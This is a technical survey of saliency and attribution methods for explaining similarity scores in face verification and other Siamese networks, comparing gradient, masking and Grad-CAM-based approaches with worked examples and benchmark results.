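Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, object that verification systems evaluate each pair independently and never compare three photographs. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) had proposed a compromise that keeps the three photographs but explains the two pairs separately. Lu and colleagues drop the third photograph, the nonmate. They say the explanation should show which regions are similar when the system accepts a pair, and which are dissimilar when it rejects one.

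Their objection is sound for a passport gate, where there is no second candidate, but not for a search through a database of faces. Williford and colleagues had such a search in mind when they asked why a system picked its top match over the runner-up. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, later added a definition for searches, in which the explanation shows the similar regions in each of the top candidates, five in their examples. This gives five separate score explanations. If all five candidates match the probe equally well around the eyes, all five maps will highlight the eyes, even though the eyes don't explain the order.

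### Why a rejection needs its own map

A similarity map of a rejected pair shows only what the two faces have in common, and even strangers' faces share something. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025), which builds a face network from small patches, finds that the nose and eyes are usually the most important regions. Masking them sharply lowers the score even when the two photographs show different people. Highlighting these regions therefore explains what raised the score, but the rejected person wants to know why it was not higher.

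When a pair is rejected, some regions may have lowered the score, and masking can find them because the score rises without them. Other regions may simply fail to match and contribute nothing. Masking these doesn't change the score, even if a match there would have led to acceptance. A dissimilarity map therefore needs a definition of what a sufficient contribution would have been, and no definition is obviously right. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since even people struggle to say which parts of two different faces differ most.

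### xSSAB: sorting the embedding by the threshold

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) uses the threshold to determine whether each embedding entry contributes enough to the score to support a match. Its method, xSSAB, uses embeddings of length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. It divides the threshold equally among the entries. An entry counts as an argument for a match if its product reaches that share, and as an argument against if it falls short.

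Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the embeddings have four entries, so each entry's share is 0.1:

| Entry | Photograph A | Photograph B | Product | Product minus share | xSSAB's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 | For |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 | For |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Against |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Against |
| Sum | | | 0.70 | 0.30 | |

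The third entry raises the score, but xSSAB counts it against the match because four entries like it would give a score of only 0.2, which is below the threshold.

To make A's similarity map, xSSAB holds B's embedding fixed and sets the weights of the "against" entries to zero. This leaves 0.7 times A's first entry plus 0.7 times its second, and the method computes the gradient of this sum with respect to A's pixels. The dissimilarity map uses the other two entries in the same way. xSSAB then takes absolute values, averages over the colour channels, subtracts the dissimilarity map from the similarity map and blurs the result. It repeats the procedure for photograph B.

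The equal shares are an assumption, since training doesn't require every entry to contribute equally. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a pixel gets the same value whether brightening it would strengthen or weaken the match.

To test the maps, Huber and colleagues altered Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset on which their face models made almost no errors. They pasted 27 small patches into one photograph of each pair. The patches came from the other photograph if the pair showed different people, and from a третьего person if it showed the same person. For ArcFace, a widely used face model, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 66% on pairs of different people and 61% on pairs of the same person. A good map should locate the patches that caused the errors, so they restored the original pixels in the order given by the map and measured how quickly the errors disappeared. Their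 measure was the area under the error curve, where lower is better.

For pairs of different people, xSSAB scored 8.34, compared with 12.96 for a random order (lower is better). For pairs of the same person, it scored 12.64, compared with 17.01. Knoche and Rigoll's masking method, xFace, did better, scoring 4.58 to 6.86 for different people and 5.31 to 7.83 for the same person, depending on the version. But xFace runs the network 2,260 times per pair and took about 12.5 seconds, while xSSAB took 0.24 seconds. On this evidence, xSSAB is better suited to a gate that must respond at once, and masking to a later investigation.

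### FGGB: one gradient map for each entry

Feature-guided gradient backpropagation (FGGB), from *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, keeps the equal shares but changes the order of the steps. It first computes a separate gradient map for each entry of A's embedding, showing which pixels that entry is sensitive to. It takes absolute values and rescales every map to the same overall size, so that an important entry with a faint gradient still contributes. It then multiplies each map by its entry's product minus that entry's share, and adds up the maps. Pixels with a positive total form the similarity map, and those with a negative total the dissimilarity map.

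In the table, the weights are 0.25, 0.25, −0.05 and −0.15. They add up to 0.30, the amount by which the score of 0.70 exceeds the threshold of 0.40, so FGGB divides the decision's margin. Suppose the first two entries depend only on the left half of the photograph and the other two only on the right half, and treat each half as one pixel. The left half then gets 0.50 and the right half −0.20. In a real network, each map covers many pixels, and the pixel values no longer add up to the margin.

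FGGB removes the signs before adding the maps, so gradients from different entries cannot cancel out, as they can in xSSAB. But this also credits a region for a matching entry even if the region lowered that entry's value. FGGB also needs one backward pass per entry, so an embedding of 512 entries takes 512 passes.

Its authors tested it by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how fast verification accuracy falls, so a low score is good. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image, so a high score is good. The table gives the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, including those of CorrRISE, another masking method:

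| Method | Similarity: deletion | Similarity: insertion | Dissimilarity: deletion | Dissimilarity: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGGB | 24.18 | 86.28 | 44.03 | 93.35 |
| xSSAB | 25.98 | 84.49 | 49.72 | 93.44 |
| xFace | 25.73 | 86.79 | 75.53 | 92.64 |
| CorrRISE | 24.51 | 86.80 | 81.36 | 89.81 |

The four methods are nearly tied on similarity maps. On dissimilarity maps, the two methods that use the threshold do much better on deletion, and the same pattern appears on two harder face datasets. FGGB, xSSAB and xFace score almost the same on insertion, so the evidence for threshold-based dissimilarity maps comes mostly from deletion.

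### Newer results on faces

Zhang and Günther retested FGGB in 2026 with less favourable results. On pairs of frontal and profile photographs, FGGB scored 90.85 on insertion, compared with 96.07 for CorrRISE and 96.24 for their own method, FAME. They had to rebuild FGGB from its description, which may account for part of the gap. FGGB's dissimilarity maps were largely empty, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the threshold.

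FAME has no threshold, so it explains the score and not the decision. It changes the probe in up to 500 small steps that each lower the similarity score, and its map shows how much each pixel has changed. For a dissimilarity map, it takes steps that raise the score instead. Zhang and Günther treat the embeddings' lengths as constants, which avoids the zero gradient for well-matched pairs. The two maps start from the same gradient with opposite signs, and because they ignore signs, they are identical after one step. They can differ later only because the gradient changes along the way. This may be why both maps highlighted similar regions when FAME compared frontal photographs with profiles.

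Other recent work changes the form of the explanation. *Found in Translation* (2025) marks both similar and dissimilar areas in a pair and adds a table of how much each named part of the face contributes. *VerLM* (2026) explains matches in sentences. Its sample explanations repeatedly cite an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes and fair skin, traits that many people share. Like the first feature in the ranking example, these traits may raise the score without singling out one person.

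### Explaining an embedding without a single partner

Sometimes there is only one photograph, and the question is what the encoder detected in it. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare the input with its own embedding. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, argue that the result is hard to interpret because it shows what keeps the embedding where it is, but not what the alternative would be. They instead compare the input with two sets of examples, a corpus (such as photographs of dogs) and a foil (such as photographs of cats), and explain the input's average cosine with the corpus minus its average cosine with the foil.

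Suppose two dogs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two cats have (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The averages are (0.9, 0.3) for dogs and (0.3, 0.9) for cats, and their difference is (0.6, −0.6). For an input with embedding (0.8, 0.6), the dot product with this difference is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. The first entry makes the input more like the dogs, and the second makes it more like the cats. Comparing the input with itself gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, where both terms are positive, so this score doesn't show that the two entries favor different classes. With one dog and one cat, the dot product with the difference is the ranking formula for the cosine, with the input as the query.

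Lin and colleagues applied existing attribution methods to this difference. To test the results, they restored an image's pixels in order of attribution and recorded how strongly a classifier assigned the image to the corpus's class. They used 100 images as the corpus and 1,500 random images as the foil. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, explaining the difference scored 0.456 with random masking as the attribution method. Comparing the input with itself scored 0.396, and using the corpus without a foil scored 0.394, so the gain came from contrasting the corpus with the foil.

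The corpus matters more when it comes from a different class than the input, as when someone asks which parts of a dog look like a cat. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the contrast scored 0.107 on this harder question and a random order scored 0.070. Comparing the input with itself scored only 0.039, presumably because it highlights what is typical of the input's class.

With CLIP, captions can replace the example images. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun, and the maps highlighted a bee when the foil was a flower, and a mountain when the foil was clouds. They warn that the method can't explain similarity to a corpus the model has learned nothing about. It will still produce a map, so a user should first check that the encoder can tell the corpus from the foil.

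## Masking parts of an input and measuring the change in score

Masking needs only the network's output, so it works on any Siamese network. It credits each region of an input with the change in score when an uninformative fill replaces that region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes this as

credit of region p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced),

where f is the model's output. For a pair, f(x) is the similarity score of x with its partner, and the partner stays the same throughout.

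Suppose a face photograph has three regions. Its similarity score with its partner is 0.2, plus 0.5 if the eyes are visible, plus 0.2 if the mouth is visible, minus 0.1 if a hat is visible. The whole photograph scores 0.8. Hiding the eyes lowers the score to 0.3, so the eyes are attributed 0.5. Hiding the mouth lowers it to 0.6, so the mouth is attributed 0.2. Hiding the hat raises it to 0.9, so the hat is attributed −0.1. This takes four runs of the encoder on the photograph and one on the partner.

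### Cutting up the input

The oldest method slides a square patch across the image and records the score at each position. *Why do These Match?* adapts it to pairs by giving each pixel the average score over the patch positions that covered it, so a low average means the pixel is important.

Fedele and colleagues object that the result depends on the window size, and that the right size can differ even between two examples of the same class. Using fixed-length windows on a spectrogram also assumes that every sound starts and ends at the same moment in every recording. They prefer segmentation algorithms, which group similar neighbouring pixels into irregular patches called superpixels. Another option is to hide named parts, such as the nose or the lower lip, as *Found in Translation* does with faces.

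Hiding regions one at a time can miss duplicated evidence, however the regions are chosen. If either eye is enough for a match, hiding just one leaves the score unchanged, so both eyes get zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that masking one region covers only one of the cases a Shapley value counts, the one in which everything else is visible. A Shapley value also counts the cases in which other regions are already hidden.

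### Hiding several regions at once

LIME, RISE and CorrRISE all hide random sets of regions and then work out what each region contributed. They differ in how they do the second step. Four masks of the example photograph are enough to show this:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 0.9 |
| Eyes and hat | 0.6 |
| Mouth and hat | 0.3 |
| None | 0.2 |

LIME fits a simple model to these scores. *The Query Channel* (2026) describes each mask as a row of ones and zeros, from which LIME finds the constant and one weight per region that best reproduce the scores. Here a constant of 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 reproduce all four scores exactly. The version for pairs in *Why do These Match?* uses superpixels and the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero.

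RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. When every region is visible equally often, this amounts to averaging, for each region, the scores of the masks that left it visible. The eyes get (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, the mouth 0.60 and the hat 0.45. The order is right, but the hat's value is positive, so the map doesn't show that the hat lowered the score.

CorrRISE, which Lu and colleagues designed for faces, calculates the Pearson correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible. The eyes get 0.91, the mouth 0.37 and the hat −0.18. The positive values form the similarity map and the negative ones the dissimilarity map. But correlations are not in units of the score, so they don't add up to it.

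The first version of CorrRISE used 500 masks, each with ten small squares of random brightness. In the extended version, Lu and colleagues use 1,000 masks, each with ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels. Their face images are 112 by 112 pixels, so one mask can hide up to 72% of an image.

### Masking one input or both

All of this leaves the partner intact. One could also mask both inputs, and *Why do These Match?* uses two garments to show why that is risky. The garments are alike if both have a special button or if both lack it. Put numbers to this and suppose the scores are:

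| | Partner's button visible | Partner's button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Query's button visible | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Query's button hidden | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Hiding the button on one garment lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, but hiding it on both leaves the score at 0.9, as if the button didn't matter. Masking both garments at random doesn't solve this problem. Hiding the query's button lowers the score by 0.5 when the partner's button is visible and raises it by 0.5 when the partner's is hidden. Since the two cases are equally common, the average effect is zero.

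The double difference, 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.0, does recover the match, and it explains the other two results. The drop from hiding both buttons always equals the sum of the two one-sided drops minus the double difference, here 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. So masking both inputs is fine as long as one keeps the four cases separate instead of averaging over them. FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues for image-text encoders, masks both inputs to estimate such interactions.

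The other objection is the amount of computation. With N masked versions of the query and M of the partner, there are N × M pairs to score, which *Why do These Match?* says takes a prohibitive amount of computation unless M is small. That is true of a model that has to process the two images together. A Siamese network compares them only at the last step, so it needs N + M runs of the encoder. A thousand masks on each side require 2,000 runs and a million dot products, which take little computation.

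A subtler problem is that the fills can match each other. Lu and colleagues mask the two faces separately because a face recognition system may match two unrelated faces when both are masked. The same effect can distort a double difference, since its last term compares one filled region with another. If the encoder represents two grey patches similarly, that term rises, and so does the apparent match between the buttons. Repeating the calculation with a different fill on each side would show how large this effect is.

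### Scoring heat maps by insertion and deletion

The deletion and insertion tests used to compare FGGB with other face methods can score any heat map. For a single pair, they record the similarity score after each step of removing or adding pixels. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

If an image has four equal-sized regions that contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to a score of 1, deleting them in that order gives scores of 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area under straight lines between these points is 0.30. Inserting the regions in the same order gives 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with an area of 0.70. A map that ranked the regions in reverse would get 0.70 for deletion and 0.30 for insertion.

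*Why do These Match?* ran these tests on two kinds of images, with 20,000 pairs of each. Polyvore Outfits contains product photographs of clothes, and its model scores how well two items go together. Animals with Attributes 2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and its model learned with a triplet loss. The tests changed 1% of the query's pixels per step. Besides the methods above, the comparison included Mask, which uses gradients to search for a small region that matters. The areas are multiplied by 100:

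| Method | Images masked | Clothes: insertion | Clothes: deletion | Animals: insertion | Animals: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Query | 57.1 | 50.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Sliding window | Both | 56.6 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| LIME | Query | 55.6 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Mask | Query | 56.1 | 51.8 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Mask | Both | 55.6 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| RISE | Query | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
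| RISE | Both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

On clothes, masking one image and keeping its partner fixed did better than masking both in all six comparisons. The gap was clear for RISE, which scored 61.2 against 58.5 on insertion, where higher is better, and 46.8 against 50.6 on deletion, where lower is better. On animals, a fixed partner did better in only two of six comparisons, and RISE's deletion score was worse with it (74.9 against 73.8). The differences on animals are about a point or less, so the evidence for the usual advice to mask only one image comes from the clothes.

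Even there the cause is uncertain. *Why do These Match?* suggests that contradictory scores, like those in the button example, may be the cause, but it also used far fewer masks on the partner than on the query, which could make the results for masking both images noisier.

RISE had the best result on every measure except deletion on animals, where LIME won. A plausible reason is that a superpixel can remove a whole part of an animal in one step. What matters in a dress may be its outline, which superpixels capture poorly. (The paper's own method, SANE, adds a named property to the heat map.)

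For faces, Lu and colleagues record verification accuracy instead of the score of one pair. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, CorrRISE reached 23.37 for deletion and 87.15 for insertion, compared with 34.46 and 82.82 for an earlier adaptation of RISE. CorrRISE also used different masks, so the correlation may not explain all of the improvement. Using more masks lowered deletion only slightly, from 24.76 with 100 masks to 23.37 with 1,000 and 23.35 with 1,500. For a quick look at one pair, 100 masks would probably be enough.

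### SINEX, step by step

Fedele and colleagues built SINEX to explain one-shot recognition with five candidates, one from each class. SINEX keeps the query fixed and makes a heat map for each candidate:

1. Compute the original score, v, of the query with the candidate.
2. Cut the candidate into segments.
3. Start a heat map filled with zeros.
4. Pick a segment and either hide it alone or hide everything except it.
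5. Compute the new score, u, and the difference between v and u.
6. Weight the difference by the segment's size and write it into the heat map at that segment's pixels.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the remaining segments.

Segmentation involves more judgement than the other steps. Fedele and colleagues recommend trying several algorithms and choosing by eye. On their images of birds and handwritten characters, two of the five algorithms they tried produced near-square blocks that missed the interesting areas. Choosing a different segmentation will produce a different heat map from the same network.

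SINEX weights by size because segments can differ greatly in area, and a large one tends to change the score more just by covering more of the image. Finally, it rescales the five heat maps together, so a reader can compare colours between candidates in the same task but not between tasks.

The two versions of step 4 measure different things. If v is 0.90 and hiding a bird's breast lowers the score to 0.60, the breast contributed 0.30 in its context. If showing only the breast gives 0.70, the breast was nearly enough on its own to produce v. The two versions can disagree, and hiding one segment works far better in the results below.

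### Random coalitions in SINEXC

SINEXC, the coalition variant, tries to account for interactions between segments. For each segment, it draws 200 random sets of other segments, called coalitions. The hide-one version hides the segment together with each coalition in turn, averages the 200 new scores and subtracts that average from v. It then weights the result by size, as before.

A Shapley value compares the score with and without a segment while the rest of the coalition stays the same. SINEXC instead always compares with the original score, so a segment also gets credit for whatever else was hidden with it.

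In the example of the face with the hat, the original score is 0.8, and each coalition hides one region besides the one being scored. Hiding the hat and the eyes gives 0.4, and hiding the hat and the mouth gives 0.7. The average is 0.55, so the hat gets 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25. By the same calculation, the eyes get 0.55 and the mouth 0.40. The ranking stays the same, but the hat, which lowered the score, now appears to have raised it. Smaller coalitions reduce this error. In the hide-one version, Fedele and colleagues got their best results with coalitions of 10% to 30% of the other segments.

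### What the tests of SINEX found

The tests covered five datasets: handwritten characters from Omniglot, bird photographs, outlines of handwritten words, recordings of speakers, and recordings of everyday sounds. Except on birds, the networks chose the right candidate in 86% to 93% of tasks. For comparison, Fedele and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the units of each layer. Each cell gives insertion, then deletion, averaged over 150 tasks that the network got right:

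| Dataset | SINEX, hide one | SINEXC, hide one | SINEX, keep one | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Birds | 0.95 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.60 |
| Word outlines | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.70 / 0.14 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.63 |
| Speakers | 0.85 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.40 |
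| Everyday sounds | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.32 |

Keeping only one segment and masking the rest did badly everywhere. On bird images its deletion result was 0.86, so removing the pixels it ranked as most important barely lowered the score. Fedele and colleagues suspect that all segments look about equally important when nearly the whole image is gone. An earlier version of SINEX that kept one segment also attributed importance to silent parts of spectrograms, and hiding one segment instead fixed this.

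Using coalitions brought almost no benefit. SINEXC, which uses them, was slightly better than SINEX on word outlines, equal or worse elsewhere, and at least ten times slower. On birds it took 1.3 minutes, compared with about five seconds for SINEX. Given how SINEXC assigns credit, there seems little reason to prefer it.

The lead over Grad-CAM and LRP is less informative than it looks. Both were run only on the encoder, without the layer that computes the similarity, so they explained a different quantity, and Fedele and colleagues say that the two are not proper baselines. The test also removes and restores pixels, which suits a method built on hiding them. Insertion results for characters are low because a few black pixels on a white page don't yet form a character, however well they were chosen.

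The heat maps were good at exposing errors. The bird network confused the rose-breasted grosbeak, which has a red breast, with the summer tanager, which is red all over. In one mistaken match, the grosbeak was distant and half covered by leaves while the tanager sat in the foreground, and the map showed that the network had relied on red colour. Correct speaker matches depended mainly on medium and high frequencies for men and on low frequencies for women. Mistakes came mainly from the opposite end of the range.

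Fedele and colleagues also moved the word outlines by 20 pixels. The average score of a correct pair fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when the outline moved down, but to 0.17 when it moved up and to the right. The maps still highlighted much the same stretches of the line after a downward move, but showed them as lowering the score after an upward move. Fedele and colleagues recommend retraining on shifted examples.

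### Regions that lower the score

Masking is weaker at finding what made two inputs different. For three of the datasets, Fedele and colleagues inserted only the segments with negative credit into a blank image. In correctly classified tasks, the areas were between 0.05 and 0.11, so these segments had almost no effect on their own. Fedele and colleagues conclude that negative segments depend on positive ones. The result may also occur because a score already close to zero cannot fall much further.

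Lu and colleagues found the same limit with photographs of different people. The score of such a pair is low from the start, so masks hardly change it, and CorrRISE has little change in score to correlate with the masks. For each mask, they therefore build a second image that keeps A's pixels inside the mask's squares and takes B's pixels everywhere else, then compare this mixture with B. The mixture scores much lower when the squares fall on a region where A and B differ.

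The two scores combine as

adjusted score = s(masked A, B) + λ × s(mixture, B), with λ = (s − 1)/(s + 1),

where s without brackets is the original score of the pair. For a perfect match λ is 0 and nothing changes. For a pair that scores 0.2, λ is −0.67. Suppose masking A's eyes or A's chin leaves the score at 0.2 in both cases, so plain masking can't tell them apart. B's face with A's eyes scores 0.5 and B's face with A's chin scores 0.9. The adjusted scores are then 0.2 − 0.67 × 0.5 = −0.13 for the eyes and 0.2 − 0.67 × 0.9 = −0.40 for the chin. Hiding the eyes gives the higher value, so the correlation marks the eyes as the greater difference.

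On Labeled Faces in the Wild, this improved the dissimilarity maps' deletion score from 79.64 to 63.65 and their insertion score from 90.23 to 93.60, but barely changed the similarity maps. The insertion score was the best of the methods tested, while FGGB had a much better deletion score of 44.99.

### Masked inputs unlike anything in the training data

Every method in this section treats a masked region as missing, but the encoder may also respond to the fill. Suppose any black square lowers the score of the face in the example by an extra 0.1, whatever it covers. The eyes then get 0.6 instead of 0.5, the mouth gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the hat gets 0 instead of −0.1. The ranking doesn't change, but the hat's value is no longer negative.

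In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, so the change was not random error. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that masking random regions sometimes harmed image classifiers' predictions more than masking the regions an explanation had highlighted. For faces, *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports pairs for which xFace's insertion and deletion results are no better than chance.

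Every way of filling in the masked part has a drawback. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that filling with zeros or averages adds black or grey spots to an image, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. For text, the paper replaces a word with a mask token and argues that this introduces nothing unnatural. I expect this to hold only for encoders trained with that token.

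The best fill also depends on the encoder. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, joined four small pictures into a collage, covered one of them and measured how far the collage's new embedding lay from normal data (lower is better). Heavy blur was the best fill for the encoder DINOv2 (1.06, against 1.39 for black) but the worst for ConvNeXt and ViT. Random noise was the worst fill for four of the six encoders, but on ViT it tied with grey for the best.

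Removing a property directly from the embedding stayed closer to normal data than any fill did, with a value of 0.65 for DINOv2. This avoids creating an unnatural image, but it doesn't test how the encoder responds to the pixels. An embedding can also look normal while the explanation built on it is wrong.

Replacing a region with plausible content gives a more natural fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a method that averages the output over values the region might have had, given the rest of the input. Suppose a face scores 0.8, and replacing the eyes with three plausible pairs gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the eyes get 0.2. With a black bar, the score was 0.3 and the eyes got 0.5. Both numbers can be right, because the black bar measures what eyes contribute compared with no eyes, while the plausible fills measure what this person's eyes contribute compared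 with other people's. The second comparison is usually more useful for a face match, but it requires a model that can generate plausible eyes, and that model can introduce its own errors.

Other remedies retrain the network on masked inputs or change its architecture so that it can ignore a region, but someone who can only query the network can do neither. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, MCal, that leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a linear layer to its outputs, so that a masked input gets the class that the unmasked input had. On medical images, text and tables, MCal matched or beat remedies that need more computation.

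MCal would need changes before it could help with similarity scores. Its linear layer can shift weight between a classifier's outputs, for example from "healthy" back to "tumour", but a similarity score is a single number. A linear correction would multiply every drop in the score by the same factor, leaving the heat map's pattern unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues also fit separate corrections for different amounts of masking, which could help with random masks because some hide much more of the image than others.

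Until someone tests such a correction on pairs, a user can run two quick checks. The first is to mask a patch of plain background. If the score falls by 0.1, a drop of 0.1 from masking another region is weak evidence that the region matters. The second is to repeat the explanation with a different fill and trust only the regions that both explanations mark as important.

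## Reading the match from the network's last layers

Masking can require running the encoder thousands of times for one pair. Faster methods reuse numbers the encoder already computes in the layers just before it reduces the input to a single vector. Most need no more than one backward pass per image, but they require access to the network's internals.

The last convolutional layer of an image encoder outputs a grid of positions with a vector at each. Each entry of the vector belongs to a channel, and a channel's values across the grid form its activation map. A channel tends to respond to one visual pattern. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains an encoder for bird photographs that has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels. Pooling then merges the positions into one vector by taking each channel's average or maximum. Text encoders also have a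 vector at each position, where a position is a token.

### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM turns activation maps into a heat map, originally for classifiers. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the activation maps, then averages each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel. The heat map's value at a position is

max(0, sum over all channels k of α_k A_k),

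where α_k is the weight of channel k and A_k is the channel's value at that position. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose photograph A has two positions and two channels, with the vector (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. Average pooling gives the embedding (0.5, 0.5), so a class with the weight vector (1, 0) gets a score of 0.5. The gradient of this score is 0.5 for channel 1 at both positions, because each position supplies half of the average, and 0 for channel 2. Multiplying each channel's value by its gradient and adding the products gives 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.5 for the left position and 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for the right.

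Photograph B can replace the class in this example. B has the vector (1, 0) at both positions, and its embedding is (1, 0), the same as the class's weight vector. Its dot product with A's embedding is therefore also 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives the same heat map. *GAM* (2021) accordingly uses one formulation for class scores and similarity scores. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) proposes a version for embeddings that reduces to ordinary Grad-CAM on a classifier.

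Averaging the gradients is harmless in this example because average pooling treats all positions alike, but it can produce a misleading map when later layers treat positions differently. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of the image. That strip still held about 22% of the Grad-CAM map, measured by Euclidean norm. HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position without averaging, put nothing there, although it left almost half of the usable area blank. Grad-CAM can produce the same error with a Siamese encoder that feeds its whole grid into a fully connected layer instead of pooling it.

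### What to use instead of a class score

Using the dot product as the replacement, rather than the cosine, avoids the gradient problem described earlier. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine's gradient was (0.0448, −0.0336). Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to this gradient under average pooling, so A's strongest channel counts against the match even though it contributes half of the dot product. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) shows that the cosine's gradient gives less weight to dominant channels in general and scatters the heat map.

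Chen and colleagues use the triplet loss. A single triplet gives an unstable map, so they average the weights over 50 triplets with the same anchor and keep only the 50 channels with the highest weights. On the bird photographs, the share of the heat map inside the box around the bird rose from 0.615 with one triplet to 0.643 with 50, and to 0.760 with the best 50 channels. A uniform map scored 0.543. Grad-CAM++, a slower variant that uses higher derivatives, reached 0.772 with one triplet and all channels, so selecting channels mostly makes up for a weakness of plain Grad-CAM.

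Chen and colleagues also report that the triplet loss gave more accurate maps than the plain difference between the two distances. The two have the same gradient whenever the loss is above zero, so the gain probably comes from leaving out triplets that the network already handles well. Because the loss falls as the match improves, the published formula gives a negative weight to the channel that supports the match. For example, if the positive has the embedding (1, 0) and the negative (0, 1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the anchor's dot products is (−2, 2). Showing evidence for the match therefore requires reversing the sign.

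A new photograph has no label, so nobody can build a valid triplet for it. Chen and colleagues give it the channel weights of the training image with the nearest embedding. This needs no backward pass, but Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020) object in *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* that, for a pair of photographs, the method explains why their nearest training images are similar, not why the photographs themselves are.

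Zheng and colleagues weight each embedding entry by comparing its values in the two images. For a pair from the same class, the weight is 1 minus the absolute difference, so entries of 0.80 and 0.78 get 0.98. For a pair from different classes, the weight is the absolute difference itself. The weighted sum of an image's own entries then replaces the class score in Grad-CAM. For triplets, they multiply the positive pair's weight by the negative pair's weight.

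The weights for similar pairs vary less than this example suggests. The method first scales each embedding to length 1, so a typical entry in an embedding of 512 entries is only about 0.04. The weight is 1 if the entry is 0.04 for both images, and still 0.96 if it is 0.04 for one and 0 for the other. An image's heat map for a similar pair would therefore look much the same with almost any partner.

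The Similar Feature Activation Map (SFAM) of Liao and colleagues computes its channel weights without gradients. It compares the two pooled vectors channel by channel, gives higher weights to channels with smaller squared differences, and rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1. The heat map is the weighted sum of the activation maps.

Contrary to what Liao and colleagues argue, a channel's weight does not always rise with its contribution to the cosine. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) have a cosine of 0.96. Their squared differences are 0.04, 0.04 and 0, so the rescaled weights are 0, 0 and 1. The only channel with any weight is inactive in both images, so the heat map is blank. Real networks have far more channels and would rarely give such an extreme result, but a channel can still have nearly equal values in both images without contributing much to the score.

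### Splitting the score over pairs of positions

Average pooling makes an exact answer possible without any gradient. If A has n positions with vectors a_i and B has m positions with vectors b_j, then

e(A) · e(B) = (1/nm) × the sum over all i and j of a_i · b_j.

The dot product of the two embeddings is the mean of the dot products over all pairs of positions. For the two photographs in the Grad-CAM example:

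| | B, left (1, 0) | B, right (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, left (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A, right (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

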